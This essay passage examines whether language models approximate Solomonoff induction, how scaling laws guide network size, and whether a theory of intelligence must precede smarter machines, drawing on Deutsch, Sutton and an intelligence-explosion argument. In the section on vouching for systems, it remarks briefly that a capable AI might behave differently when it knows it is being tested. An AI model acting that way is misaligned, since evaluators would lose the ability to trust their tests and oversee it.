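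A mixture that gives the KT code less weight can trail it by more, so a larger gap would be acceptable if it stopped growing. Zenil and colleagues therefore extended the streams to 256 digits for some of the models. For the three nearest the limit, the gap settled at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would for mixtures that give the KT code a weight between 2^−7 and 2^−13. The gap was still growing for three others.

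Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models don't estimate Solomonoff induction, but I think their measurements support a narrower conclusion. Solomonoff's own predictor can trail the KT code by up to the length of the shortest program for that code, which could easily be more than 128 bits on an ordinary machine. A gap that is still growing after 256 digits may also stop growing later. The tests do show that these models lack the small, reliable limit on losses that makes a mixture useful on short sequences.

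Another of their tests checked whether a model's probabilities could come from any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs. They could not in 80 of 91 runs, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. But Solomonoff's predictor would fail this test too, since it also gives some probability to sequences that none of these programs prints.

The results also depend on how the digits are presented. Larger models seemed to weight programs more like the ideal mixture in one family and less like it in another, but putting a space after each digit removed much of the trend in the first family. Rescaling also discards the probability that a model gives to anything other than 0, 1 or 2, which was as much as 83 per cent for one checkpoint. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they found no effect of scale in either direction. Their largest model had 35 billion parameters, so the measurements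 don't cover the leading commercial systems.

The paper also recommends that AI systems include a method that Zenil, one of its authors, helped develop. The method estimates complexity by running huge numbers of small programs and counting their outputs. In a separate experiment, methods that search a list of 11,250 rules were given 16 bits from one of the rules and predicted the next 64. A small transformer, trained only on those 16 bits, was right 54.4 per cent of the time. The search was right 65.4 per cent of the time when it gave shorter programs more weight and 74.8 per cent when it weighted all the matching rules equally.

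This comparison gives the search an advantage, because its list includes the right rule and the transformer had no pretraining from which to learn such rules. It also fits poorly with the paper's main theme, because the search did better without the preference for short programs that distinguishes Solomonoff's mixture from others.

### When a small error becomes a large one

Even a network trained on exactly the right data will fall slightly short of the ideal mixture. By Li and Teng's bounds, from October 2026, a shortfall of η bits of log loss over whole sequences costs little on average but can cost a great deal on a single source. If η is 0.01, the average extra squared error is at most η × ln 2, or about 0.007, but for a source with a 20-bit program it can be of the order of

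η × 2^K = 0.01 × 2^20 ≈ 10,500

up to a constant factor. The ideal predictor's own error on that source is at most about 14.

The worst case requires an opening that is rare under the mixture but certain under the source. Suppose the opening has probability 2^−20 under the mixture, and the predictor then gives equal chances to 0 and 1 for each of the next 10,485 digits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the log loss, but only about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture has this opening, so the expected extra loss is less than 0.01 bits. When the data come from that source, each prediction adds 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of more than 5,000.

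The average is a reasonable guide to benchmarks that combine many common tasks, and Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models do well on them and still fail badly in rare cases. Between the two extremes, they find that if developers give a rare family of tasks a tenth of the training data, the extra error on that family is of the order of log2 10 + η/0.1, or about 3.4, however rare the family was before. This is a theoretical reason to add data on important but uncommon tasks.

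Changing the reference machine has a similar effect. If each machine needs a c-bit interpreter to run the other's programs, the term that depends on η can grow by a factor of 4^c, which is about a million for a ten-bit interpreter. An approximation that is good relative to one machine can therefore be poor relative to another, even on average.

An η of 0.01 is also very demanding, because it is the total for a whole sequence. A network that loses an extra 0.01 bits per token on texts of 1,000 tokens has an η of 10. Nobody can measure η against Solomonoff's mixture, because the mixture is incomputable. Li and Teng's results for finite training data assume that test sequences are the same length as training sequences, so they offer no guarantee for the longer sequences on which the transformers failed. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked.

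### Which approximation the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that a network trained on log loss approximates the Bayesian mixture of the sources in its training data. The approximation is close on average when the network is large enough and the sequences are no longer than those in training. The context-tree experiment shows this directly, and Li and Teng's bounds explain why average performance can look good when performance on individual cases doesn't.

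The evidence doesn't support the claim that today's language models approximate Solomonoff's mixture, except in the sense that any computable predictor does. The sources they learn to predict are mostly people, and the weight given to each source depends on what people wrote. Networks also seem to have a bias towards simple functions, which probably helps them generalise, but nobody has shown that this bias follows program length. A network trained on the output of random programs does approximate the mixture in a stronger sense, in the limit of unlimited data, computation and network size. Nobody knows how close any actual network has come.

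Zenil and colleagues describe an experiment that would test the stronger claim better than their own measurements do. It would use sequences that ordinary compressors compress equally well but that come from programs of very different lengths. A predictor that approximates Solomonoff induction should learn the sequences from short programs sooner, whereas one that relies on statistical patterns should perform about the same on all of them.

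## Why these ideals gave engineers little to work with

Today's networks approximate a mixture of the sources in their training data, and their builders got there with almost no help from Solomonoff's or Hutter's work. The usual explanation is that the ideals are incomputable. Others are that the search they require takes too much computation, that their prior has little to do with human data, and that they don't address the decisions engineers have to make. Incomputability explains the least on its own, because engineers make good use of limits they can never reach.

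### Limits that engineers can calculate

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency, however well somebody builds it. In modern terms the maximum is

1 − (temperature of the cold side)/(temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/800, or 62.5 per cent, of the heat into work. No useful engine reaches this maximum, because it would have to run infinitely slowly. But if a power station works between those temperatures at 42 per cent efficiency, its designer knows that better machinery can add at most 20.5 percentage points. The formula also shows that hotter steam would raise the maximum itself.

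Claude Shannon found a similar limit for communication in 1948. A line with a bandwidth of B hertz, whose signal is R times as strong as the noise, can carry at most B × log2(1 + R) bits per second with as few errors as we like. For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second, so a modem that sends 9,600 uses about a third of it. Shannon's proof relied on randomly chosen codes, which no receiver could decode in a reasonable time, so it gave engineers no practical way to reach the limit. But they could calculate how far their codes fell short of it, and by 1993 they had codes that came within about a decibel.

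Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, explain that Shannon entropy is the lowest average number of bits per symbol a compressor can reach when we know the source's probabilities. For a single object, the limit is its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that prints it, which is uncomputable. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, so we know that a compressor using 0.50 is within 7 per cent of the best possible. With real text we don't know the source's probabilities and can't compute K, so we can only compare compressors with each other. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip, a common compression program, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, counting the program itself, while the best known entry in a public benchmark gets it down to about 97.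 Nobody knows whether the shortest program that prints the text takes 90 megabytes or 20.

AIXI gives a designer even less to work with, because its expected reward is incomputable and depends on the reference machine. If an agent earns 70 per cent of the available reward in a game, its designer can't use Hutter's formula to find out whether a perfect learner with the same experience would earn 71 per cent or 99.

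The theory can give engineers a usable number when someone restricts it to a small enough class of sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues could compare their transformer with the exact mixture for context trees, but only because they had generated the data themselves and knew what kinds of source had produced it. Nobody has a comparable list of possible sources for English text, and Li and Teng's bounds don't solve the problem because they depend on a shortfall that nobody can measure. Incomputability therefore matters for a narrower reason than people usually give. Engineers could still have used an agent they couldn't build as a standard if they had been able to calculate its score.

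### The search that the definitions omit

Solomonoff and Hutter define the best prediction or action by weighing every program, so their definitions don't need a way to find the good programs. In *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, Özkural (2018) points out that Solomonoff's description specified no efficient algorithm and that the computation required grows exponentially with program length in the worst case. With 1.2 × 10^24 operations, Levin search could run every program of about 70 bits, or less than nine characters of text, for 1,000 steps. The same number of operations could train a neural network with 100 billion parameters.

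The network achieves so much more with the budget because it is trained by gradient descent. Flipping one bit of a program usually breaks it, and the broken program's output doesn't help us choose which bit to flip next. But a tiny change to one of a network's parameters changes the loss by a tiny amount, so each parameter has a slope that shows which direction reduces the loss. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

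*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a network needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more for the backward sweep, for a total of six. Finding the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time would instead take an extra run of the network for each parameter, or 100 billion extra runs for a network with 100 billion parameters. The backward sweep takes about as much computation as two runs.

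The theory of universal AI doesn't imply that gradient descent should find good solutions. The loss can have many local minima, and gradient descent may settle in one that isn't the lowest. Engineers learned by trying it that the method works. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that neural networks optimise and generalise better than the classical theories of learning can guarantee or explain.

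How much the omission matters depends on what we think intelligence is. On one view, only a learner with limited resources needs abstractions and shortcuts, so a theory of an unlimited learner leaves out most of what we should want to understand. But one can argue that the hard part was making a search prefer simple hypotheses, and that ordinary network training seems to do this by default, as experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest. In that case the ideal may describe the result of learning fairly well. I find this plausible as an account of what networks end up doing, but it doesn't help someone building a network, who still needs the search.

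Some theories besides the speed prior also account for the computation that thinking requires. Genewein and colleagues mention thermodynamic bounded rationality, a 2013 framework for decisions by agents that can process only limited information. They also point out that brute-force approximations of AIXI are certain to improve with more computation, but that each equal step in intelligence would require far more computation than the last.

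### A prior made from human data

Suppose that a learner has to complete the sentence "The capital of France is". There are about 12 million strings of five letters, and "Paris" is not simpler than most of them. A learner that knew only the alphabet would incur about 23.5 bits of log loss on it, while a network trained on enough text incurs almost none. Much of what a language model has learned consists of similar accidents of history and convention, which no short program could generate from scratch.

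Solomonoff's predictor would also learn such facts if it were given the same text. If the source's program were a billion bits long, the dominance bound would limit the predictor's extra loss to at most about 0.0003 bits per token, averaged over three trillion tokens. The generic prior is therefore a small handicap for an ideal learner with a great deal of data, but a large one for a practical learner that starts from nothing, such as MC-AIXI-CTW.

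People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, as evidence that no general learner can exist. For example, suppose a learner has to predict a function that turns seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, and it has seen the correct output for 100 of the 128 possible input combinations. About 268 million functions (2^28) agree with everything it has seen. For each of the 28 remaining combinations, half of those functions give "yes" and half give "no". If all of them are equally likely, every learner gets 14 of the 28 right on average, whether it follows the obvious pattern or always predicts the opposite.

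The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every function is equally likely. Most functions, like most long sequences, have no short description, so a world that fit this assumption would be almost pure noise. Solomonoff's prior gives simple functions more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and some learners are better than others under that prior.

One method can work on text, images and games if they have enough structure in common, so the theorems don't show that we need a different learner for each subject either. Simon and colleagues argue that this shared structure must be why deep learning succeeds on all of them. One of their examples is Zipf's law, which holds in many languages. The tenth most common word occurs roughly a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth roughly a hundredth as often. Images and sounds also have regular patterns at different scales.

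Özkural reported in 2018 that the no-free-lunch theorem had encouraged neural network researchers to build knowledge of each domain into their designs, although theorists of general AI disputed the principle. Later experience has mostly supported those theorists. The transformer was first used for machine translation. Simon and colleagues write that, given the same computation, data and training recipe, it performs about as well on images as convolutional networks, which have built-in detectors for local patterns. This fits the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods do best as computation grows.

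The theorems show that a learner's assumptions have to come from somewhere. Developers supplied most of these assumptions by training models on human writing, which was probably the most important choice of prior anyone has made. Solomonoff's theory gave them no reason in advance to make that choice, because it treats all universal machines as equally good, including those that need very long programs to produce English text.

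### Choosing a size for the network

Engineers have to choose an architecture, an optimiser and a dataset, and decide how to divide their computation between model size and training data. AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, has no size and no training run, so the theory has no formula for any of these choices. Engineers can make the last one using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

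Suppose that a company can afford 1.2 × 10^24 operations. By the count of six operations for every parameter and token,

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

so a larger network has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, looked for the best compromise by training transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data and computation were plentiful, the loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95, and the same rule held over six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered much less. A network of six wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

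"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger networks. With ten times the operations, the best network would have about 5.4 times as many parameters and train on 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and for two years the leading models grew while their training sets stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so both double when the computation quadruples. They fixed nine budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 operations and trained networks of many sizes on each, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run used the whole budget. At each budget the loss fell as the network grew and then rose again, so they could read off the best size. Two other methods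 gave similar answers.

The groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Kaplan and colleagues trained every network on the same long schedule, in which the learning rate fell towards zero only at the end, and estimated the effect of shorter training from losses in the middle of the run. A network that trains for less time does better if its learning rate falls sooner, so according to Hoffmann and colleagues those estimates made short training look worse than it is. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' networks were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

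Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = E + A/parameters^α + B/tokens^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model of the text, A/parameters^α is the loss added by having a finite network, and B/tokens^β is the loss added by training it on finite data. A given amount of computation is best divided so that a little more would help equally whether it went to parameters or to tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the amount of computation. With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20.

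If the company uses 20 tokens per parameter, then 1.2 × 10^24 = 120 × parameters², which gives 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. With GPT-3's proportions, it would instead train a network of about 340 billion parameters on about 590 billion tokens.

E also lets engineers estimate how much room for improvement is left, which they couldn't do with AIXI. The estimate holds only for one kind of text, and only if the formula stays accurate far beyond the runs that produced it.

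Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at a compute budget nearly 200 times larger than the largest of the nine. DeepMind had already used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. With the same number of operations, the team trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text. On multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

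### How practice moved on

Developers now train most models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how the ratio has changed. The figures for the first four models come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
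| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2, smallest version (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3, 8B version (2024) | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 |

The figures for Llama 2 come from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) and those for Llama 3 from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). These models are not exceptions. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives the ratios for 257 models whose developers published both numbers. The median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion.

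The rule of 20 minimises the loss for a given amount of training computation, but a popular model also has to answer a huge number of requests, and a smaller network needs less computation for each one. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations to train. Under the rule, that much computation should have gone into a network of about 77 billion parameters, which would probably have had a lower loss but needed nearly ten times as much computation for every token it wrote. A small network is also preferable when a model is run many times on one question and an answer is chosen from the results. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* offers a method for dividing computation between training and use.

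DeepSeek-V3 supports the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter less strongly than it appears to. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) multiplies the model's 671 billion parameters by 20 and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, about 37 billion, for each token. The amount of computation depends on the parameters in use, and the model was trained on about 400 tokens for each of those.

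### What scaling laws don't predict

A scaling law predicts average log loss, which is not what users care about. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text in a standard collection and did better in 51 of the 57 exam subjects, but it did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The two models also produced toxic text at nearly the same rate. Nobody could have worked out these results from the formula. For Genewein and colleagues, one of the main uncertainties about further scaling is whether new abilities will arrive smoothly or in jumps.

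Training after pretraining is outside these laws as well. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning made R1-Zero much better at mathematics without adding a single parameter.

Scaling laws may also summarise what happens without giving the full cause, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody yet knows why the loss falls as a power of network size, data and computation, and no theory reliably predicts the exponents for realistic networks in advance. Engineers have to train a series of smaller networks and fit the formula to the results.

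### Where the theory of deep learning stands

Simon and colleagues believe that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. Even so, they write that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of the field, and that engineers found most of their training methods by trial and error.

The clearest case of theory guiding design concerns the learning rate. In the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a narrow network is too high for a wide one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out mathematically how the starting parameters and learning rates should change with width so that a network keeps learning new features however wide it becomes. With their rules, known as μP, the best learning rate stays nearly the same at every width. Engineers can therefore save money by tuning a small network and using the same settings for a large one.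 The mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths.

Theory has also suggested some optimisers, the procedures that use gradients to update a model's parameters. But nobody can explain in general why one optimiser beats another, or why Adam and Muon, which adapt their steps during training, consistently do better on language models than plain gradient descent.

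More often the explanation follows the experiment. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves around a network during training. When they computed each step from all the training data, the curvature rose to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stayed there. With a learning rate of 0.01, that limit is 200. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with a curvature of 250, each step would multiply the distance from the bottom by 1 − 0.01 × 250 = −1.5, so the network would overshoot by more each time. Real losses have more complicated shapes, and theorists later showed that overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature. They still can't explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues list this among ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, along with predicting the exponents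 of scaling laws and explaining what makes a good optimiser.

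## Must a theory of intelligence come before smarter machines?

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning that would explain machines engineers have already built, whereas people who make the theory-first claim think the explanation has to come before the machines.

### What defenders of the claim say

In his 2012 Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch blamed the failure to build AGI on "a severe log jam of misconceptions". In his view, the prevailing misconception is that minds extract theories from repeated experience. He wrote that a programmer who doesn't understand Popper's alternative, conjecture followed by criticism, has no idea where to start.

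Deutsch thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, and he didn't expect it to be complicated. He reasoned that humans can create new explanations and apes cannot, so the information needed must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, found a gap in this argument. If general intelligence needs four abilities and chimpanzees have three of them, the difference in DNA accounts only for the fourth, but a programmer starting from nothing has to supply all four.

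Language models haven't changed David Deutsch's mind. In *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview from Sana, he estimated that they had roughly doubled his writing speed and hoped they would improve further, but said their direction was "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. Asked what a sign of AGI would look like, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with that property would have it, rather than anything in the machine. He said he wanted to see this theory more than an AGI.

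Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, builds on Deutsch and Popper and argues that a lack of theory, rather than of data or scale, limits progress towards AGI. One of his arguments is that a language model's design fixes which functions it can represent, and training only chooses among them. If none of them expresses the right hypothesis, more text won't help, and an engineer has to change the design. This is correct, but the basic design of a human brain doesn't change much with learning either, and Thomas takes people as his example of general intelligence. People extend their reach with paper and computers. Developers extend a model's reach similarly by letting it keep notes and write and run programs, and Thomas himself counts external memory among the changes that enlarge the set of hypotheses a model can represent.

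His other main argument is that watching the world doesn't always reveal what would happen if someone acted on it. Suppose a lamp and a pump are on together half of the time and off together the other half. If the lamp triggers the pump, switching on the lamp always starts the pump. If the pump triggers the lamp, switching on the lamp by hand has no effect on the pump, which will still run only half of the time. Watching can't tell us which is true, but trying the switch might. This limit applies to a learner that never acts and knows nothing else about causes. Modern agents do act, and human writing is full of reports of what happened when somebody tried something. Thomas's result therefore covers fewer systems than his conclusion does.

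*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that a builder would need to model. It also assumes that builders have to model a mind before they can make one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a milder position. Some researchers think that present systems can't reliably make the conceptual leaps needed for the next breakthroughs, so people will have to make them. That would require new ideas, but the transformer was a new idea too, and its inventors had no theory of intelligence.

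### The argument from the record

The case against the theory-first claim goes as follows:

1. If nobody could build much smarter machines without a theory of intelligence, machines would have stopped improving until one arrived.
2. Machines improved enormously, although no theory of intelligence has won general acceptance.
3. One complete formal theory did exist, and the builders of successful systems hardly used it.
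4. So a theory of intelligence is not a prerequisite for smarter machines.

The conclusion follows from the first two statements alone. The third rules out a possible objection, that Solomonoff and Hutter had supplied the theory in time and that engineers were relying on it without saying so.

If "smarter" means able to do more of the tasks that people find hard, then anyone who claimed in 2012 that nobody could build machines much smarter than those of the time without a theory of intelligence was wrong, as the ARC-AGI scores alone suggest. The progress since then is also evidence against the same claim about today's machines, but it doesn't refute it, because nobody has yet built machines much smarter than today's.

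### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seven decades of AI research that general methods that can use more computation are eventually the most effective. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. If the available computation were fixed, researchers could improve a program only by building in human knowledge. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and general methods can use all of it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

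The bitter lesson is bitter because expert knowledge does make a program better at first. Suppose it makes a program as good as one with ten times the computation. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, so a general method would catch up in about 20 months. With cheaper hardware alone, which provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, catching up would take nearly six years.

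Sutton's account fits the history of the transformer and of scaling laws, but it contradicts Deutsch less than it seems to. Sutton warns against building in what people know about a particular subject, such as chess, while Deutsch wants an explanation of how anybody comes to know anything. A program that used such an explanation would be a general method. People also have to invent general methods, as they did with backpropagation and Q-learning, because more computing power alone doesn't produce them.

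### Whether AIXI was the theory that Deutsch wanted

The neglect of AIXI counts against the view that the field lacked a formal definition of intelligence, which Hutter held to some extent in 2012. It is much weaker evidence against Deutsch, who was asking for something AIXI never offered.

Commenters in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quote a passage from the full essay in which Deutsch recalled seeing calendar years begin with 19 on thousands of consecutive days. When a year first began with 20, he wasn't surprised, and he concluded that his expectation couldn't have come from extrapolating the past. Several commenters answered that he was describing a very crude kind of extrapolation. A predictor that had seen the full number of every year from 1900 to 1999 could consider the rule "add one each time", which gives 2000. Solomonoff's predictor gives this rule substantial weight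 because a short program can express it. One commenter also took Deutsch's silence about Solomonoff, in an essay so concerned with induction, as a sign that he didn't know the theory.

The commenters are right that Solomonoff's predictor would handle the calendar. But in defending induction this way, they assume a list of hypotheses that already contains the right rule, while Deutsch was asking where the rule comes from. Solomonoff includes every program in the list, which avoids the question and requires an impossible amount of computation. Neither Solomonoff nor Hutter explains how people think of a few good hypotheses among the vast number available.

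Deutsch also argued that programmers could not get a new explanation from a program by specifying the output they wanted. To list the acceptable explanations of dark matter, they would already need to have found them. A commenter replied that a programmer needs only a way to check an answer, which can be much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 and 97 do is easy. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero mainly by checking its final answers and rewarding the correct ones.

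Deutsch's argument therefore fails wherever a program can check answers that it couldn't have produced. It still has some force for explanations of dark matter, because a bad explanation can fit all the existing data if its author adds enough special assumptions. Deutsch considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts, and nobody has a way to check that automatically.

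### Mathematics in 2026

Deutsch also answers that the record shows the wrong kind of progress. A summary of his Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence talk, *Knowledge creation and its risks*, includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". Thomas makes a similar distinction by defining competence as the ability to use explanations to solve problems, and intelligence as the efficiency of creating explanations. These definitions let him say that many modern systems have high competence and low intelligence.

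Definitions like these could make the claim impossible to refute, but Deutsch has accepted a possible counterexample. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If developers built such a system by enlarging and tuning networks, and nobody could explain how it thinks, general intelligence would have come before a theory of it.

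No system has done that, but some have produced new mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and candidate refutations of a widely used assumption about how hard some computing problems are. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model that it hasn't made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

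These results are strong evidence against the view in *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* that language models only "remix" their training text, because that text contained no proofs of open conjectures to copy. They are weaker evidence against Deutsch's view. In the Sana interview, he compared much of what people do, such as adding 357 to 753, to a game with a well-defined objective. He contrasted this with the work of gardeners, who are still deciding what the garden should be while they work on it. Proving a stated conjecture also has a well-defined objective, although it would be absurd to call it mindless, as Deutsch calls the addition. He could still say that mathematicians chose most of the problems.

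The remaining failures are in learning. A deployed model doesn't usually learn from its mistakes, because its parameters don't change when it makes errors in use, as Thomas points out. When developers do train it further, the new training can overwrite old abilities. Models also need far more data than people do. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would need about 300,000 years to hear the equivalent of three trillion tokens. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes the effect of scale as "broader narrow intelligence", meaning a system that covers more tasks but still depends on people to redesign or retune it for new ones.

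These gaps are serious and close to what Chollet meant by a lack of intelligence, but that doesn't mean closing them requires a theory. Engineers may find by trial and error how to make networks learn continuously, as they found dropout and experience replay, or they may fail for decades. The mathematics results show that machines can do very hard intellectual work before this is settled.

### Going beyond what people know

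Most of the record is about machines catching up with people by learning from human writing. A defender of the theory-first claim could accept all of it and still argue that the method will stop working near the human level, where there are no better examples to learn from.

One version of this worry concerns models that learn from their own output. Zenil and colleagues point out that a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's distribution will, at best, reproduce it. Sampling errors may make the successor different, but nothing makes the difference an improvement. In their simple model, each generation learns from a mixture of its predecessor's output and outside data. If the outside share is a constant 10 per cent, 35 per cent of the original error remains after ten generations. The error can keep falling even if the outside share shrinks towards zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3,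 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the original error remains after nine generations.

They conclude from this that a change must be tested by something other than the model itself, such as an experiment, a proof checker or measured engineering performance. None of these tests needs a theory of intelligence. The rules of Go don't define intelligence either, but AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, with only the result of each game to learn from.

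Machines can therefore pass the human level without a theory in subjects where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Progress may be much slower where checking requires a clinical trial or a new particle accelerator. Genewein and colleagues think that training on self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data. They also think present methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

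### The theories that did help

Engineers have relied on theory, and the argument from the record would be wrong if it meant otherwise. Log loss, gradient descent and Q-learning came from information theory, statistics, optimisation and the mathematics of sequential decisions, and today's AI systems would not exist in anything like their present form without them.

These are theories of communication, estimation and decision, and none of them explains how a mind works. A weaker version of the theory-first claim could require only theories of this kind, but it would not fit Deutsch's 2012 statement that AGI was a matter of philosophy, "not computer science or neurophysiology". It would also give no reason to expect a delay, because the theories already exist.

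Steam engines are the usual comparison. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Builders in between knew a good deal about metal, valves and air pressure. Carnot's theory then helped people design better engines, and a theory of intelligence might do the same for AI, even if the first capable machines are built without one.

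Evolution is a better counterexample, because natural selection produced human beings, who have the ability Deutsch wants to explain, without a theory of any kind. One commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* doubted that programmers could evolve an AGI, because they would need some measure of which candidates were getting closer. Another replied that evolution had already succeeded once. The doubt was fair in 2012, but log loss on a very large body of text has since turned out to be such a measure for many abilities. Nobody knows whether it is one for the ability to create explanations. Evolution took billions of years, so its success shows that a theory isn't necessary in principle, but not that engineers can do without one in practice.

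### Building a system and vouching for it

A company may be able to build a system without being able to predict what the system will do. Scaling laws, for instance, don't predict how a model will behave when someone gives it access to a computer network. Developers who can't work out this behavior in advance have to test for it, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

The difficulty is already visible in a review by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of a risk report issued in February by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The report's case about the risk from models that do AI research relied partly on a survey about the use of the models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and noted that in its own earlier research it had found it hard to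 get accurate answers to such surveys.

A good theory would probably help here, just as it lets engineers calculate a bridge's safe load without breaking the bridge. A theory may not be the only thing that could help, since drug regulators rely on large trials to approve medicines whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. But a capable system, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is in a trial.

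The theory Deutsch wants might not provide assurance either. He wrote in 2012 that a program inherently unable to break its predetermined constraints would lack creativity, the defining attribute of a person. On that view, a correct theory of general intelligence would explain why nobody can guarantee what an AGI will think.

### What follows for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If smarter machines required a theory of intelligence first, that would be a barrier to such an explosion, because each advance would have to wait for a scientific discovery that engineering couldn't hurry. The record of AI progress removes most of the reason to believe in this barrier, but it doesn't show that an intelligence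 explosion will start.

Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff, a founder of the formal theory, with the first discussion, in 1985, of hyperbolic growth in AI that improves itself. Suppose research speed takes two years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because faster research brings the next one sooner. The doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Solomonoff called the end of such a curve the "infinity point". Under exponential growth, every doubling would take two years.

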